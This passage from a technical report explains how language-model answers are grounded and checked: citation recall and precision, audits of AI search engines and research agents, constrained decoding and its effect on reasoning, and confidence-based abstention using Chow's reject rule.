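|---|---|---|
| The notice period is three months. | Clause 14 | Full |
| Senior staff must give six months, and holiday builds up meanwhile. | Schedule 2, clause 9 | Half from each |
| You must resign in writing. | Clause 9 | None |
| The company may pay you instead of having you work your notice. | Clause 15, clause 14 | Full from clause 15, none from clause 14 |
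| Many employers will agree to less if you ask. | Nothing | None |

The citations fully support three of the five sentences, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Of the six citations, two each support a whole sentence and two each support half of one, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. If software deleted the two unsupported sentences, recall would rise to 100% and precision to 4/5, but the employee would get a shorter answer.

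Both measures are needed because a system could raise its recall by citing every page it found after every sentence, but its precision would then be very low. Both also depend on where the citations are placed. Liu, Zhang and Liang credit a citation only to the sentence that contains it, so a three-sentence paragraph with a single citation at the end could not score above 33% on recall, even if the source supported all of it. OpenAI's guide, however, suggests placing citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long.

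### GopherCite and ALCE

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early attempt to train a model to back up its answers. DeepMind built GopherCite from a model with 280 billion parameters. It read web pages from Google Search, then wrote an answer followed by a quotation, and software restricted the quotation to exact text from the page.

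Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. They also compared answers in pairs and chose the better one. Menick and colleagues used these choices to train a reward model to score answers, then trained GopherCite to produce answers that scored well. To answer a question, the system generated up to 64 candidates and kept the one with the highest score. If that score was below a set threshold, it replied "I don't know".

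On 115 factual questions from Google users, raters found 80% of the system's answers both plausible and supported, close to the 83.5% for human-written answers and evidence. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the figure was 67%. When it declined about 30% of the questions, these rates rose to 90% and 80%.

These rates measure support, which can differ greatly from truth, as Menick and colleagues showed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false beliefs, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The format encourages such mistakes because the model must quote something, and few pages state that a drink does not give people wings.

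GopherCite's evaluation depended on human raters, which made it expensive to repeat. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark that calculates citation recall and precision automatically. ALCE uses an entailment model, trained to classify whether one text follows from another, to check whether the cited passages support each sentence. ALCE's precision rule differs slightly from that of Liu, Zhang and Liang but also gives 4/6 for the resignation example.

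ChatGPT scored about 73% on both measures for one set of factual questions when it had five passages to draw on. On harder questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE measures fluency and correctness separately. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, nine later studies reused the benchmark.

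### What audits have found

Liu, Zhang and Liang applied their measures to four AI search engines in early 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each, including past Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four human annotators compared the answers with the cited pages.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
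| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat lowers the average recall a lot. The other three systems average 65%, so about a third of their sentences still lack full support. Bing Chat's high precision came partly from copying or closely paraphrasing its sources, which sometimes had little to do with the question.

Medicine is a harder test, because a reader may not recognise an unsupported claim. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called SourceCheckup. One model writes questions from medical texts, the model under test answers with sources, and a checker splits each answer into statements and looks for each one in those sources. Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o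 with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The failure rate is higher for whole answers because an answer fails if any of its statements is unsupported. If each statement had a 70% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with four statements would pass only 24% of the time.

Deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, cite many more pages. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine search engines and agents and used GPT-5 to judge whether each listed source supported each statement. GPT-5's own deep research mode did best, with 79.1% of its citations accurate and 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by any listed source. In its ordinary web search mode, only 31.4% of citations were accurate. For Perplexity's deep research mode, 58% of citations were accurate, but 97.5% of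 relevant statements had no support.

DeepTRACE's figures are probably good only for rough comparisons. The judge's verdicts correlated at just 0.62 with human ones, and Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile, because the averages imply about six citations per answer, three or four of them accurate, but fewer than one relevant statement with support. For both figures to be right, most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant to the question.

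Some agents still fail the simplest check, whether the page exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses from ten models and agents. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of the addresses did not work, and 3 to 13% also had no saved copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The researchers classed this second group as hallucinated, though some may have been real pages that nobody archived. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest hallucination rate, 13.3%, and gave about 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once been real pages. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to citing pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this.

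The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers, which cut the share of dead links to below 1% for each. The smaller GPT-5 nano also called the tool but kept proposing addresses it had already flagged. Software that deletes dead links would avoid this problem, because it works whether or not the model acts on the tool's results.

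A citation can pass an existence check and still be irrelevant to the reader. *BizSage* (2026), which presents a research agent of that name, compares the references in the agent's literature surveys with those of rival systems. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. This comparison comes from a competitor, so it may not be neutral.

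Agents that divide the work among several models can also lose track of which source supports which claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through three deep research systems. In two of them, the main problem shifts from invented content to citation errors at later stages, while in the third it is invented content throughout.

Most of the models in these audits are at least a year old, so current rates may well be lower. The figures also don't form a trend from 2023 to 2026, because the audits measure different things.

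### Citations attached after the fact

None of these audits tests whether citations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite, a practice that Wallat and colleagues call unfaithful by design. Citations added this way are also less likely to support the answer. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from training alone and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model read the passages first and cited as it wrote. The answers were almost as correct (38.3% against 40.4% on ALCE's measure), so the model often answered correctly but the search didn't find a passage that supported what it had written.

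Citing while writing makes faithfulness possible but doesn't ensure it. GopherCite, for example, reads the documents c before answering question q, but writes its answer before choosing a quotation:

p(answer, quote | q, c) = p(answer | q, c) × p(quote | answer, q, c)

The documents can influence the answer, but the model picks the quotation to fit an answer it has already given. Menick and colleagues state that their method is not designed to guarantee faithfulness.

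Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG. They took short phrases from the model's cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without any supporting facts to other documents, and asked the same questions again. If the model now cited an altered document for that phrase, it was probably matching words instead of using evidence.

The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited in the group with the highest rate, though the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that may be unfaithful. Some of the documents in that group may also have supported the claim before anyone altered them. The experiment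 shows that Command R+ can cite a document for the wrong reason, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use.

A more direct test is to change the relevant fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes. The name-changing test described earlier is similar, but it tests the whole answer rather than each citation. This kind of test is worth the extra model calls in a sources-only mode, because a post-rationalised citation can make an answer from parametric knowledge look as if it came from the documents.

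### "Cited, therefore verifiable"

Gao and colleagues list easy verification among the main benefits of citations, and it is the usual argument for requiring them. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Every factual claim has a citation.
2. The reader can open the cited source.
3. The reader can tell from the source whether it supports the claim.
4. Somebody actually makes the comparison.

Requiring a citation is easy, because software can block any sentence without one. Ensuring that readers can open the cited source is harder. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the pages they tried, because the pages were paywalled or missing, and expected that users would not be able to read them either.

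Readers can more easily judge whether a source supports a claim when the source is short. For this reason, Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages rather than the whole web pages that commercial engines cite. But a short quotation can't support every claim. As Menick and colleagues point out, supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would take a list of every president's occupations. An exact quotation can also mislead, for example if it comes from a study that others have failed to replicate.

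The main objection is to the last premise, since readers may seldom open the sources. Liu, Zhang and Liang concede that users may not bother, especially when an answer seems helpful and confident. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that many people lack the time, database access, language skills or medical knowledge to check. If nobody compares the claim with the source, the citation may only make the answer look more reliable.

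One reply is that software can check the sources people don't read. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that checks medical answers claim by claim against source documents. A checker can also improve answers before anyone sees them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall score, which raised average recall from 73.6% to 84.8%. Part of that gain could be an artefact, because the same entailment model chose and graded the answers, but human raters also found the citations better.

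This reply is fairly strong, but the reader must then trust the checker instead. SourceCheckup's checker agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time, and Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports that this was more often than the physicians agreed with one another. The checker still disagreed with the consensus on about one statement in eight. Such a checker also judges only whether a source supports a statement, so it would pass GopherCite's answer about Red Bull if it read the slogan literally.

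Citations are useful even if no reader clicks on them, because software can check them. Comparing a claim with one named passage is much easier than searching the web for evidence. An operator can therefore require a citation for every claim, have software check that the passage exists and supports the claim, and withhold any claim that fails. The system will then answer less, and it will withhold some correct claims because their citations were badly chosen.

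## Restricting which words the model may produce

Constrained decoding restricts which words a model may produce while it is writing, whereas a citation check can withhold a claim only after the model has written it. The rule might require a particular form, such as one number in a labelled field, or permit only text that occurs in a given collection of documents.

### How masking works

The payroll reply {"notice_months": 3} is written in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Forcing a model to produce this form takes four steps:

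1. The developer writes a schema or a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid outputs. Here the rules require one field, "notice_months", containing a whole number.
2. Software compiles the rules into an automaton. This is a list of states that records which characters may come next in each state and which state each character leads to. After the colon, for example, the next character must be a digit, and after a digit there may be another digit or the closing brace.
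3. A token often spans several characters, so the software works out which tokens fit each state. Where the automaton expects a digit, "12" fits but "three" doesn't.
4. As the model writes, the software keeps track of the state, sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero (this is the masking), rescales the others so that they sum to one, and picks from those.

In symbols, the new probability of token yₜ is

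p_C(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) = p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) × 1[yₜ fits] / Zₜ

The term 1[yₜ fits] is 1 if the automaton permits the token and 0 if it doesn't. Zₜ is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens.

A simple automaton can't match brackets that may be nested to any depth, so for programming languages the software also keeps a running list of open brackets. Preparing a large grammar can take a long time. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a method that does this about 18 times faster than existing methods without slowing down the masking.

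Masking guarantees valid form only when the model finishes its output. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% in models whose weights anyone can download. Some of the remaining invalid outputs probably reached a length limit before the closing brace.

### Twelve weeks becomes twelve months

Masking checks only the next token, which can distort the answer. Suppose a form requires a number followed by "months", and the correct answer is three months. The model gives "12" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "3" a probability of 0.4. After "12" it nearly always continues with "weeks", so "months" has a probability of only 0.1. After "3", "months" has a probability of 0.9.

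Both numbers are valid first tokens, so masking has no effect until the second token, where it blocks "weeks". A model that would have written "12 weeks", which is nearly right, now writes "12 months".

A better method would choose among the valid answers in proportion to the probability that the unrestricted model writes each one. That probability is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "12 months" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "3 months", so the method would choose "3 months" with probability 0.36 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 86%.

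| Method | "12 months" | "3 months" (correct) | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Masking | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| True conditioning on validity | 14% | 86% | 0% |

In this example, masking is slightly more accurate than no constraint but much less accurate than true conditioning. If the correct answer had been twelve months, however, masking would have been right 60% of the time and true conditioning only 14%. True conditioning keeps the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid answers, so it helps when those probabilities favor the correct answer.

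In 2024 Kanghee Park and other researchers named this goal grammar-aligned decoding. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, set out the formula:

p_G(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ∝ p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) × c(y₍≤t₎)

Here c is the probability that the model would reach a valid ending if it continued freely. In the example, c is 0.1 after "12" and 0.9 after "3". Masking sets c to 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however unlikely the model is to write it.

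Calculating c exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, which is rarely feasible. The simplest alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs until a valid one appears. In the notice example, this would take between two and three attempts on average. But when Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write test scripts for SQLite, a database program, only 2 of 500 attempts were valid.

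Park's method, ASAp, records each invalid output it generates and removes that output's probability from later attempts. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), this works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but it is slow when there are many different errors, because ASAp has to generate each one before it can remove it. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the true distribution than samples from plain masking.

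Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked output, cut it at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest under masking. The software compares the model's probabilities for the two versions, corrects for how likely masking was to propose each one, and decides which to keep. If it always rewrote from the beginning in the notice example, it would accept every proposed change from "12 months" to "3 months", but only one in nine of those in the other direction. After enough rounds, "3 months" would come up 86% of the time. *AdapTrack* (2025) instead backtracks when it reaches a forbidden token and adjusts the earlier choices. It came closer to the model's own distribution than masking or ASAp did on four datasets.

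### Allowing only text from a collection

The same technique can limit a model to text that occurs in a set of documents. *1-PAGER* (2023), which describes a system for finding evidence, writes the rule like this. If the model has written the string k so far and D is the collection, the permitted next tokens are

V(k) = {v : k followed by v occurs in some document in D}

Software needs a fast way to look these tokens up. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2022) describes SEAL, a search system that uses an FM-index, which is a compressed index of every string in the collection. In the paper's example, the model has written "carbon" and the documents continue with only "tax", "dioxide" or "atom", so the software blocks everything else. Lookup time does not grow with the size of the collection. SEAL uses the resulting strings to find documents, and another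 model produces the answer.

In *From RAG to RICHES* (Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski, 2024), one model does both jobs. It switches between free text and exact text, and the constraint applies only to the exact text, which is enclosed in special markers. For example, when asked which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, the model first writes a short note about what to look for. It then produces a sentence from the collection stating that Shirley Temple played the part, writes another note, and produces a second sentence stating that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. Finally, it writes the answer in free text.

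A model can easily start a sentence that has no useful ending in the collection, as in the "12 months" problem. To reduce this risk, Jain and colleagues keep several partial sentences at once and drop those that turn out badly. They do this only for the exact text, since a free note can be worded in many ways.

This kind of constraint makes the quoted text traceable, but the conclusion can still be wrong. Asked who had a baby at 100 in the Bible, RICHES produced one sentence giving Sarah's age at Isaac's birth as 90 and another giving Abraham's as 100, then answered "Sarah and Abraham". In the version with stand-alone statements, the sentences RICHES copied were also not Wikipedia's original text. Another model had rewritten Wikipedia passages into short sentences beforehand, replacing words like "he" with names. RICHES copied those sentences exactly, so any mistakes in the rewriting would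 carry over.

A mode that allowed only exact quotations would avoid errors in a free-text conclusion, but its answers could still mislead. If a contract reads "The notice period is three months unless the employee is senior staff", quoting only the first six words omits the exception. Such a mode also couldn't tell the lead analyst that the contract leaves "senior staff" undefined, because no clause states this.

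### Whether a fixed form harms reasoning

Developers have long suspected that models reason worse when they must answer in a fixed format. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested this on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The reasoning tasks were school mathematics, tracking shuffled objects, and joining the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". Scores on these tasks generally fell as the format rules became stricter. On classification tasks, models did about as well with a setting called JSON mode as they did in free text, and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was markedly better in JSON mode at choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

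The order of the fields explains part of the loss. On the letters task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after the answer can't improve it. When Tam and colleagues later tried GPT-4o mini with a fully enforced schema, the gap was much smaller. It scored 91.7% on mathematics with the schema, compared with 94.6% in free text, and did slightly better with the schema on the letters task.

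Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied on behalf of dottxt, a company that sells structured-generation tools and therefore has an interest in the result. Kurt found that the comparison had used different prompts. One prompt for the JSON condition told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool, and mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts:

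| Task | Free text | Enforced structure |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The difference on the letters task is about six questions out of 150, which could be due to chance. These results are good evidence against a large loss, but weak evidence that structure improves reasoning.

Kurt also showed how much the scores depend on the way software extracts an answer from free text. In the same set of recorded replies, a strict search pattern found the correct answer in 35%, a second language model in 57%, and a more flexible pattern in 61%. For example, a strict pattern written to find "AAAR" would miss "AAA R".

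### Why room to reason matters

A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can do more calculation by writing out intermediate steps. A grammar that permits only a fixed, finite set of answers, such as yes or no, leaves no room for those steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proved that under such a grammar the model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is.

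Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links is thought to lie outside TC⁰. A suitable model can solve this problem with enough intermediate steps, but it can't with a one-word answer unless TC⁰ turns out to include a larger class, NL. Most experts doubted this when the proof appeared. The proof doesn't apply to grammars that allow unlimited text, so adding a field for reasoning avoids this limitation.

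Banerjee and colleagues built this into a method, CRANE, that lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, applies the grammar until a closing marker, and then lets it write freely again. On mathematics problems with symbols in place of numbers, Qwen2.5-Math 7B got 29% right under an ordinary constraint, 29% when it reasoned without a constraint, and 38% with CRANE.

The results also suggest that masking alone did little harm. In eight of nine models, ordinary constrained answers scored within two percentage points of free answers given without any request to reason first, and in the ninth they scored five points higher. On a separate task, translating sentences into formal logic, the grammar allowed reasoning in comments, and the constraint raised the scores of all three models tested.

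Lee and colleagues more directly separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. They asked six downloadable models for answers in four formats, first by instruction alone and then with masking as well. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when masking enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for a format. Models tended to write less when they had to use one, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

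Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in only 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting models think in a hidden scratchpad first also helped with reasoning, although it worsened results in 11 comparisons and didn't help with writing.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked to answer in a particular format. But when Lee and colleagues used masking to force GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, another data format, its accuracy fell by 59 points, to about 30%. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Masking caused no comparable drop with JSON,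 so OpenAI may have trained the model mainly on JSON.

A causal analysis cited in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. This result and the later experiments make it unlikely that masking harms reasoning in general. But asking a weaker model to reason inside a form often reduces its accuracy.

### Wrong answers in valid form

Even if masking doesn't reduce accuracy, it can make errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gave simple problems to three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and either asked for JSON in the prompt or enforced a schema that had room only for the answer.

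| Result | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in valid form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid form | 49.5% | 88.9% |

With enforcement, a program that reads only valid output would receive almost as many correct answers (11.0%, compared with 12.0% without it) but far more wrong ones. Without enforcement, the program could reject malformed replies, so they acted as accidental abstentions. Coverage was then 61.5% and selective risk about 80%. Enforcement raised coverage to 100% and selective risk to 89%.

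The effect varied by model. SmolLM2 became more accurate with the schema because it had been so poor at producing JSON without it. In a smaller experiment with four models, scores also improved when the models had space to reason. They scored 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that included a field for reasons, and 40.7% when they solved the problem freely before formatting the answer.

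In one test, Ray gave Qwen2.5 1.5B 200 requests to book meetings. The model produced valid JSON every time, with or without enforcement, but the share of correct bookings fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when Ray enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. In one case, the model got the date, time, person and topic right but booked 180 minutes instead of the 30 the user asked for, an error that a calendar program would not catch.

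### When masking cannot reduce accuracy

This result is hard to square with a theorem by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding* (a different team from the one behind the name-changing test). Let y* be the correct answer and r the reasoning that the model has already written. Masking changes the probability of y* to

p_C(y* | x, r) = p(y* | x, r) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ p(y* | x, r)

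Each Zₜ is the share of probability that the mask permits at step t on the way to the correct answer. No Zₜ exceeds 1, so dividing by them can't make the correct answer less likely. In the notice example, Z₁ is 1 because both numbers are permitted, and Z₂ is 0.9, so the correct answer's probability becomes 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40, matching the table. The theorem guarantees only that masking does no worse than no constraint, not that it reaches the 86% that true conditioning gives.

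The comparison must use the same prompt, reasoning and expected format, and the correct answer must satisfy the constraint. If these conditions had held in Ray's calendar test, accuracy could not have fallen by 43.5 points, except by chance. Ray doesn't identify the cause. The decoding software may have blocked some valid outputs, for instance by imposing a particular order of fields or spacing, or the prompts or settings may have differed.

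Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven downloadable models, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. They separated three kinds of constraint:

- **Format constraints** fix the layout but allow any answer in it. They added little when a model already followed the format.
- **Validity constraints** also use what is known about the answer, such as that joining four last letters must give exactly four letters. These produced the most consistent gains, up to 17.4 percentage points.
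- **Reasoning constraints** control how the model reasons, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step". They usually helped on mathematics, but one model lost 6.6 points on competition problems.

The largest validity gain came from Llama 3 8B on the letters task, where accuracy rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. Typically, a model had identified the right letters in its reasoning but then wrote "oya" instead of "oyaa", or put spaces between the letters. The constraint corrected these errors. A second, larger model that read Llama's reasoning and extracted the answer scored 68.7% without any constraint, so most of the gain probably came from recovering answers that Llama had already worked out.

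When the prompt and format stayed the same, constraints matched or improved accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues therefore attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats. Some forms of constraint can still lower accuracy. With constraints on, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on the letters task when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. For Qwen3.5 27B, a much stronger model, the scores were 93.3% and 95.7%. Whichever explanation for the losses is right, a weaker model should reason before the constraint begins.

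### Schemas that force an answer

The theorem assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint, but it doesn't when the schema has no place for that answer. Suppose a contract doesn't mention a notice period, but the payroll schema accepts only a whole number. Without a constraint, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "null" (JSON's marker for a missing value), 0.2 to "3" and 0.1 to "1".

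Masking blocks "null" and rescales the probabilities of the other two answers, so the model now answers "3" about 67% of the time and "1" about 33%. It would have abstained 70% of the time, but with this schema it always invents a number. The payroll program receives {"notice_months": 3}, the same output it would receive if the contract contained that number.

The same can happen with any closed list. Choosing from 49 diseases helped Gemini because the correct diagnosis was always on the list. A patient with any other disease would still receive one of those 49 diagnoses, and the more strictly software enforced the list, the less chance the model would have to indicate that none of them fit.

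None of these studies measured how often a missing "unknown" option produces invented answers. Nguyen and colleagues ran a related test that blocked the expected answer but left reasonable substitutes. They asked models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then allowed only words such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 points, depending on the model. A field that accepts only numbers has no substitute for "the contract doesn't say", so accuracy could fall much further there.

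If the field may contain either a number or "null", the correct answer satisfies the constraint again and the theorem applies. But for the lead analyst, "null" would leave out the reason, which is that the notice period depends on an undefined term. A better schema would put a status field first, with options such as "stated", "not stated" and "depends on an undefined term", followed by the number and a short explanation. A mode limited to exact quotations needs a similar exception, such as one permitted sentence stating that the documents don't answer the question.

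An "unknown" option lets the model abstain, but the model may not choose it. RefusalBench and the name-changing tests showed that models often answer when their sources are insufficient, even if they are free to decline. An operator should therefore test the schema on documents that lack the answer as well as on those that contain it.

The masking software could also warn the operator when Zₜ, the share of probability on permitted tokens, is low. It already calculates this value, which is only 0.3 in the contract without a notice period. A low value means the model was likely to write something the schema forbids. That may be harmless, since the model could have been about to write "three" instead of "3". The operator would need to check which tokens the software had blocked, and pay particular attention when "null" was among them.

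## Answering only when confidence is high enough

A schema can include an "unknown" option, but the model still has to choose it. Software can instead estimate the probability that an answer is correct and withhold the answer if the estimate is too low. Researchers call this selective prediction. C. K. Chow studied it in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, and set out the best possible rule for when to withhold an answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

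### The reject rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

The system should answer when this is above zero, which means when

p > L / (1 + L) = t

The last column applies the rule to an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct.

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Suitable use | Average score for answering at p = 0.7 |
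|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Suggestions that somebody will check anyway | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | An employee's question about a contract before a meeting with HR | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | A payroll program that acts on the answer unchecked | −2.0 |

Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty c to an abstention, and answers when p is above 1 − c. This is the same rule with c = 1/(1 + L). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2, which corresponds to L = 4 and a threshold of 0.8. The decision depends only on whether the probability is above 0.8, so the system answers at both 0.88 and 0.96.

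Chow proved that the rule gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions if the system knows the exact probabilities, but real systems only have estimates. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that a single threshold may then not be best. They sorted remote-sensing images of English farmland into five types of land, and a separate threshold for each type gave higher accuracy at the same rate of abstention. They tuned the thresholds on their test data, which makes the gain look larger than it is, but the reasoning applies to language models too. If a contract assistant is overconfident about dates but not about names, it needs a higher threshold for dates.

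### Coverage and selective risk

Many operators can't put a number on L. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that must decide when to return control to the driver. Such operators prefer to look directly at how many errors remain at each level of coverage. Let κ(x) be the system's confidence in its answer to question x. The system answers if κ(x) ≥ θ, so each value of θ gives one level of coverage and one selective risk, the error rate among the answers given.

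Plotting selective risk against coverage for every θ gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to image recognition. One of their networks misclassified about 6.5% of small photographs, but less than 1% of the 79% on which it was most confident.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, had earlier asked how much coverage a system can keep if it must never make a mistake. A system can always reach zero risk by answering nothing. Their best strategy answers only when every candidate rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. With a finite number of candidate rules, this guarantees some coverage, which grows with the amount of training data. With infinitely many, even ones as simple as straight lines, the system can't safely answer anything in some cases.

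Here is a risk-coverage curve for ten questions, listed from the most to the least confident answer. Each row shows the result if the system answers that question and all those above it.

| Question | Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Correct | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Correct | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Correct | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
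| 5 | 0.88 | Correct | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.85 | Correct | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.70 | Correct | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

The curve does not rise steadily, because the system made a confident mistake on question 4. Its error rate is lower if it answers six questions than if it answers four.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains that, for a finite set of questions, this area is the average of the selective risks at each level of coverage. Here it is 0.19. A perfect ranking, with all six correct answers at the top, would score 0.11, and a random ranking would average 0.40.

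### Ranking and calibration

The ten confidences rank the answers fairly well, but they are too high. They average 82%, while only 60% of the answers are correct. Suppose software replaces each confidence with its cube, so that 0.99 becomes 0.97 and 0.80 becomes 0.51. The average falls to 61%, close to the actual accuracy. The order of the questions stays the same, so the curve does too, but a given threshold now puts the system at a different point on it.

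| Error cost and threshold | Original confidences | Cubed confidences |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1, t = 0.50 | 10 answered, 4 wrong, score 2 | 7 answered, 2 wrong, score 3 |
| L = 3, t = 0.75 | 7 answered, 2 wrong, score −1 | 4 answered, 1 wrong, score 0 |
| L = 9, t = 0.90 | 4 answered, 1 wrong, score −6 | 2 answered, 0 wrong, score 2 |

Good ranking makes a good trade-off possible, and good calibration lets an operator find it by setting the threshold t to L/(1 + L). A system can have either without the other. If it gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, it would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it could only answer all of them or none. Conversely, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that a badly calibrated score can still rank answers almost as well as possible.

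Calibration is usually the easier of the two to repair. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions with four options and used 1,000 of them to correct its token probabilities. A temperature of 4.1 corrected them best. If GPT-4o put 99% on one option and split the rest evenly, this would reduce the 99% to about 57%. Kumaran and colleagues state that such a correction leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. That is strictly true only with two options, because with four the corrected confidence also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability.

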